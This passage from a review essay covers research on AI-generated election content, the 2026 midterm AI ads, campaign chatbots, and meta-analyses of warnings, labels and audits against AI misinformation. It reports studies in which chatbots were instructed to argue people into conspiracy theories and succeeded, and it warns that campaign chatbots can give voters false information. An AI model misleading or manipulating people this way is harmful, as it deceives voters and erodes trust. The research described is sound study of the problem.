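Simon and Altay's last argument is that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the effect would have shown up in the polls or in turnout. This works only for large effects, because a half-point shift could decide a close race and still be hidden by ordinary polling error. They accept this limit, saying the evidence "rules out strong, measurable effects of AI on elections" but leaves room for subtler ones, and they want much better data.

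*Brave New Ballot*, from the International Foundation for Electoral Systems (IFES), argues that concern is still warranted because the volume of synthetic content is likely to grow and because its misuse can damage democracy in ways other than deciding who wins. International IDEA's *AI and Information Integrity* (2025) supports the second point, finding that people in Brazil and Mexico had disproportionately targeted women and LGBTQIA+ candidates with demeaning AI content made without their consent. A candidate who withdraws or stops campaigning because of such abuse is harmed even if the same party wins the seat.

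Speakers at the Ash Center agreed that most of the fears about 2024 had not come true, but noted that several politicians had dismissed unflattering real events as AI-generated. A database of AI uses would presumably miss such claims, because the politicians making them haven't used AI.

### The 2026 midterms

The prediction about volume came true quickly, at least in American advertising. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, cites figures from the journalism institute Poynter showing that spending was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle and that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The increase is so large partly because spending in 2024 was tiny, at most about $62,000. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reported that observers had identified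 more than 200 AI-made commercials by late October. That is close to the IPIE's worldwide total of incidents for 2024, though an advertisement is a smaller unit than an incident.

The AI-generated political ads don't seem to have worked. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports heavy Republican losses at every level of the ballot. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. A large effect in the Republicans' favour is therefore hard to believe, though a small one is possible, since Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes.

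Campaigns now also use chatbots to talk with voters privately. In *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, Bayar (2026) warns that the chatbots may give out false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes similar experiments with text messages.

Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a survey in which 8 percent of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. They also report an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton, in which most chatbot answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate about 92 to 95 percent of the time. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish.

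This shift is a problem for the IPIE's method. A deepfake has to circulate to influence voters, so journalists can find it. If a chatbot gives one voter the wrong polling date, probably only that voter sees the message. A count of news reports from the 2028 elections could therefore show fewer incidents even if voters were getting more false information from AI.

### Advice to election authorities

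The paper has a Summary for Policymakers, *Generative AI in Electoral Campaigns: Mapping Global Patterns*. The work's stated purpose is to inform recommendations that improve election administration, strengthen trust in elections and raise turnout. In its announcement, the IPIE gave only general advice, saying that government agencies should base policy on such evidence and use it to set priorities. Trauthig also called for support for the responsible use of AI in democracies.

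A policy brief from the University of Ottawa is more specific than the announcement. It recommends, among other things, that governments prohibit misleading AI-generated content in elections, that parties adopt a code of conduct, and that electoral authorities set up independent teams to prevent and respond to AI-driven disruption.

The IPIE's figures on sources suggest roughly how many incidents each measure would reach. A party code would cover the roughly 54 incidents that came from candidates and parties, though many of those may have been harmless. A prohibition works best against a known offender within the country's jurisdiction, but about two-thirds of the incidents had a foreign or unidentified source. A response team can correct a false polling date without knowing who invented it, so it looks like the most useful of the three based on these figures.

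Such teams need staff and money. Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst who spoke at the meeting that Bode and Groome describe, said that American election officials often can't access useful AI tools, and that those who can may lack the skills or time to use them well.

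## Reviews of research on AI-generated misinformation and its remedies

Experiments can show whether false content changes participants' beliefs, which expert surveys and incident counts cannot. The IPIE has pooled such experiments twice, in a 2023 meta-analysis of misinformation on social media in general and in a 2026 report on misinformation made with AI, *Confronting Misinformation Produced by Generative AI*. The 2026 report's best-supported finding is that people believe falsehoods somewhat less if they first receive a short explanation or warning. Whether this also makes them better at telling true from false is much less certain.

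### How the pooling works

The 2026 report pools 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's release notice, *New Synthesis Report*. All the studies were randomised controlled trials. In a typical trial of a remedy, researchers randomly split participants into groups, show everyone the same false item, and give only one group a warning or label. Participants then rate how accurate or credible the item is.

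Different studies use different scales, so reviewers first convert each result into an effect size:

d = (average rating in the treated group − average rating in the untreated group) / standard deviation of the ratings

If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a warning that lowers the average by 0.45 points has an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. (Reviewers often drop the minus sign when they report reductions.) They then average the effects and give more weight to the precise ones. In the random-effects model that the IPIE used in 2023, each study's weight is

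w = 1 / (v + τ²)

where v is the study's sampling variance, which is smaller in larger studies, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects from one study to the next. A large τ means that the average is a poor guide to any particular remedy. In the IPIE's *Platform Responses to Misinformation* (2023), for instance, corrections had an average effect of 0.55 with a τ of 0.46. Taken at face value, those numbers put most true effects somewhere between −0.35 and 1.45, so some corrections might do harm while others work extremely well.

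The 2026 findings cover how accurate, credible or believable people judged the content to be, not what they shared or how they voted. The 24 publications are also few once reviewers divide them by type of content, remedy and year. They supplied 60 effects, but effects from the same experiment often share participants or materials, so these probably amount to fewer than 60 independent tests.

### Text and deepfakes

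In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026) summarise the report for the IPIE, where both hold scientific posts. They conclude that text is the most immediate and persuasive risk from generative AI. More recent studies report that participants find false AI text more credible than before, often more credible than truthful information, while scepticism toward deepfakes has grown. Meanwhile, the researchers who answered the IPIE's own 2026 survey were increasingly worried about AI video.

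This trend comes from comparing studies that different teams ran with different materials. Newer AI text may score higher because the models write better or because the newer experiments used less familiar topics, and 24 publications provide little basis for separating the two explanations.

*Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) reports a single experiment in which 982 Americans saw false claims as text, AI-generated still images or real videos taken out of context. The claims concerned the disappearance of flight MH370 and the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Visual content was not consistently more effective than text, and the videos were more credible only on Ukraine. This supports the IPIE's advice not to fixate on deepfakes, but it doesn't show that text is the greater danger.

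Growing scepticism may also protect people less than it seems to. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes tests in the United States and the Netherlands in which deepfakes hurt politicians' reputations even when viewers realised they were fake. The IPIE found that people trust fake images less, which EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub*, a digest for people who work on disinformation, summarised as people getting "better at spotting fake images". But someone who had stopped trusting photographs altogether would also trust fake ones less, without being any better at spotting them.

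There is good evidence that AI text can mislead. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 Americans in total. Some participants read a misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics (the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone), which the researchers assembled from ChatGPT's output. These readers agreed with its claims more than people who read a neutral text, and it made no significant difference whether the byline named ChatGPT or a human. In the second experiment, the effect of the ChatGPT version works out at about 0.85 standard deviations, which is large. But the researchers measured it within minutes and chose a topic on which few people hold firm views.

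Most of the pooled studies used static passages like this one. Valenzuela and Herasimenka think this makes their estimates conservative, because chatbots appear to be more persuasive. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows at least that conversation can mislead. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. The chatbots could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and participants whose chatbot argued for the conspiracy reported more trust in AI afterwards. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

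### Warnings before exposure

The IPIE's most consistent result is that preventive corrective information, given to people before they see misleading content, makes that content less credible to them. This information can be a brief explanation of how AI generates text, a reminder that AI makes errors, or a prompt to think about accuracy. Valenzuela and Herasimenka report that such measures lower the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations.

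If ratings in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a reduction of 0.17 standard deviations means that about 57 percent of untreated people find the falsehood more credible than the average treated person does. For a reduction of 0.43, the share is about 67 percent, and for a warning with no effect it is 50 percent. Valenzuela and Herasimenka argue that a shift of this size matters on platforms with hundreds of millions of users. That is plausible if the effect holds outside the laboratory, but people may stop reading a notice they see every day.

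A drop in belief is also not always an improvement. Imagine people who believe 60 percent of true headlines and 40 percent of false ones. After a warning they believe 50 percent of the true ones and 30 percent of the false ones. Researchers can separate suspicion from discernment with an index from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of true items believed) − z(share of false items believed)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. In this example d′ goes from 0.51 to 0.52. People have become more suspicious and hardly any more discerning.

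Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, found a similar result among 897 Canadian adults. One group watched a two-minute video on how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to fake a news story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Participants then judged four genuine news items and four AI-generated ones. The odds of calling an item fake were 16 percent higher in the video group than among people who saw no video, and the increase applied to genuine news too. The two groups were essentially the same at telling genuine items from fake ones, with a d′ index of 0.14 with the video and 0.12 without it.

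A meta-analysis limited to ratings of the false items would count that video as a success. The evidence that the video increased suspicion is slightly weak, though, because the main test treated roughly 7,200 ratings as independent even though each participant gave eight, and an index of participants' bias towards answering "fake" did not differ significantly between the groups.

The video may have failed because it gave no tips on how to spot a fake. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports that teaching people the strategies behind misinformation improved their judgement without making them more cynical. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that training helped analysts tell real images from AI-generated ones. Teaching people such skills is therefore probably better than only warning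 them.

Help from AI may not teach people to spot misinformation on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a month-long study in which people debated claims with a chatbot. Their accuracy rose by 21 percent while they had its help, according to EU DisinfoLab, but by the fourth week their unaided ability had fallen 15.3 percent below its starting level.

Spearing and colleagues compared a warning before a misleading article with a correction after it. In their second experiment, the warning alone, a passage on how AI invents evidence, reduced reliance on the article by 0.25 standard deviations, while a 77-word fact-check afterwards reduced it by 0.36. Only the fact-check's effect was statistically significant, but the two effects did not differ significantly from each other, and 0.25 falls inside the IPIE's range. With about 100 people in each group,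 the researchers had planned to detect effects of roughly 0.4 or more, so they could easily have missed a real effect of the size the IPIE reports.

In their first experiment, a similar warning reduced reliance by only about 0.07, and ChatGPT's own notice that it "can make mistakes" had no detectable effect. The IPIE recommends reminders much like that notice, although participants in this experiment saw it after the article rather than before.

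Combining a warning with a fact-check reduced the article's influence the most, by about 0.65. Spearing and colleagues say the combination eliminated that influence, but their data are also consistent with a remaining effect of around 0.2. Platforms should probably use both where they can. A fact-check requires someone to have found the falsehood first, so a warning may be the only option for new claims.

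### Labels, then and now

In 2023 the IPIE was much more positive about content labels. IPIE (2023) reviewed 588 publications and found that the remedies researchers most often endorsed were corrective information, media literacy, content moderation and labels. Only 21 of the publications reported effects that the IPIE could pool, and it excluded three of those for a high risk of bias, which left 18 publications containing 43 studies. Howard probably contributed to this work, since the meta-analysis cites a conference paper on the same subject by Herasimenka, Howard and four colleagues.

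The IPIE's 2023 summary for policymakers, *Strategies for Improving the Global Information Environment*, described a "growing scientific consensus" on labels and corrections. By 2026 the IPIE was warning that labels have highly variable results and are not reliable on their own. The evidence changed less than the IPIE's view did. The average effect for labels in 2023 was 0.72, but individual effects ranged from 0.09 to 2.88, and the more consistent groups of studies gave much smaller figures. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) found effects close to those smaller figures for labels on misleading AI images.

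| Labels tested | Source | Effect on judgements or belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | IPIE, 2023 | 0.72 |
| Labels on political misinformation | IPIE, 2023 | 0.35 |
| Text with a warning sign | IPIE, 2023 | 0.22 |
| "Manipulated" | Wittenberg and colleagues | 0.27 |
| "False" | Wittenberg and colleagues | 0.23 |
| "AI-Generated" | Wittenberg and colleagues | 0.14 |
| Made with AI and could mislead | Wittenberg and colleagues | 0.34 |

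The labels themselves are also different. Most of those in the 2023 analysis told readers that someone disputed a claim or that it was false. A label that says only "AI-generated" describes how someone made an image, and readers have to guess what that implies about its truth. (The corrections differ too, because in 2023 most of them came after the falsehood.)

Wittenberg and colleagues tested both kinds of label on 7,579 Americans in late 2023, using images that had circulated online. Every label reduced belief, but labels that mentioned only AI barely affected whether people said they would share or like a post. All the images were misleading, so the experiments didn't test how the labels affect honest uses of AI. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI label made both true and false headlines seem less accurate.

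Other results are just as mixed. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that, in a representative sample of British adults, labels made an article seem less accurate but had few broader effects. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* describes messages that moved views on policies by almost 10 percentage points, and labeling them did not weaken the effect. The Debrief reports a study of science posts in which AI labels could raise the credibility of misinformation and lower trust in correct information. A label meant to reduce deception should probably state that the content may mislead, not just that it is AI-generated.

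### What the IPIE concedes

Valenzuela and Herasimenka acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe, and that people may behave differently in a controlled experiment than while scrolling. The IPIE made the same criticism of American samples in 2023. *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (Stefkovics and Gere, 2026) extends the evidence to 27 European countries but still leaves out most of the world.

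They also concede that research takes years while AI changes within months. Spearing and colleagues published in June 2025, but ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the article used in their first experiment. The results for advance warnings may remain valid longer than those for deepfakes, because the effect of a warning to check the evidence depends less on how good the fakes are. Valenzuela and Herasimenka repeat the IPIE's usual requests for platform data and research across more regions, and they also want platforms to test label designs rigorously before relying on them.

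### AI audits

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system against stated standards. Audits shift some of the work of spotting falsehoods to the companies that build the systems, whereas warnings and labels leave it to readers. The IPIE's panel on AI audits, led by Wendy Chun, recommended a global auditing framework, and the IPIE's *Summaries for Policymakers* presents the recommendations as a set of standards and features. In press releases, the IPIE called for "proactive oversight" of AI and then urged world leaders to deliver global transparency standards at the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

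A common framework would make it harder for a company to pick the country with the easiest audit. But governments would first have to agree on what to test, who should do it and what counts as passing. The experiments on misinformation give some idea of how hard that would be.

Costello and colleagues instructed chatbots to promote conspiracies, so an audit of ordinary use would have missed much of what they found. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to do so. Models evidently differ in ways an auditor could measure. A company could run such tests itself, but it would have an incentive to choose easy prompts, so outside auditors with real access would be more convincing.

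Setting the pass mark may be the hardest part of an audit. Tulin and colleagues' video would pass if the test were whether people call false news fake more often, but it would fail if the test were whether they can tell false news from genuine news. The IPIE blamed a lack of standard measures for the exclusion of so many studies from its 2023 analysis. None of the eleven countermeasures it listed that year was an audit, and the experiments it pooled do not show whether audits reduce misinformation. The case for audits rests on the reasonable argument that somebody should check, rather than on a measured effect.

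### AI in peacebuilding

In September 2025, the IPIE published a review of more than 600 studies on AI and peacebuilding, the work of preventing violent conflict or helping societies recover from it. The IPIE called AI a "double-edged sword" in this field and mainly recommended that human rights guide the design of such systems.

The larger number of studies, six hundred compared with 24 publications, mostly reflects how widely the IPIE searched rather than how much more evidence it found. In 2023 it could pool effects from only 18 of 588 publications, or about 3 percent. If research on peacebuilding resembles research on misinformation, a review of this size can describe the uses and risks of AI well and still contain few measurements of whether a given tool reduces violence.

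The recommendation on human rights doesn't depend on such measurements. A system that analyses messages from a conflict zone could expose the people who sent them even if its analysis were perfectly accurate. Costello and colleagues' results suggest a further risk, that whoever controls a chatbot meant to counter rumours in a conflict could instruct it to spread them instead.
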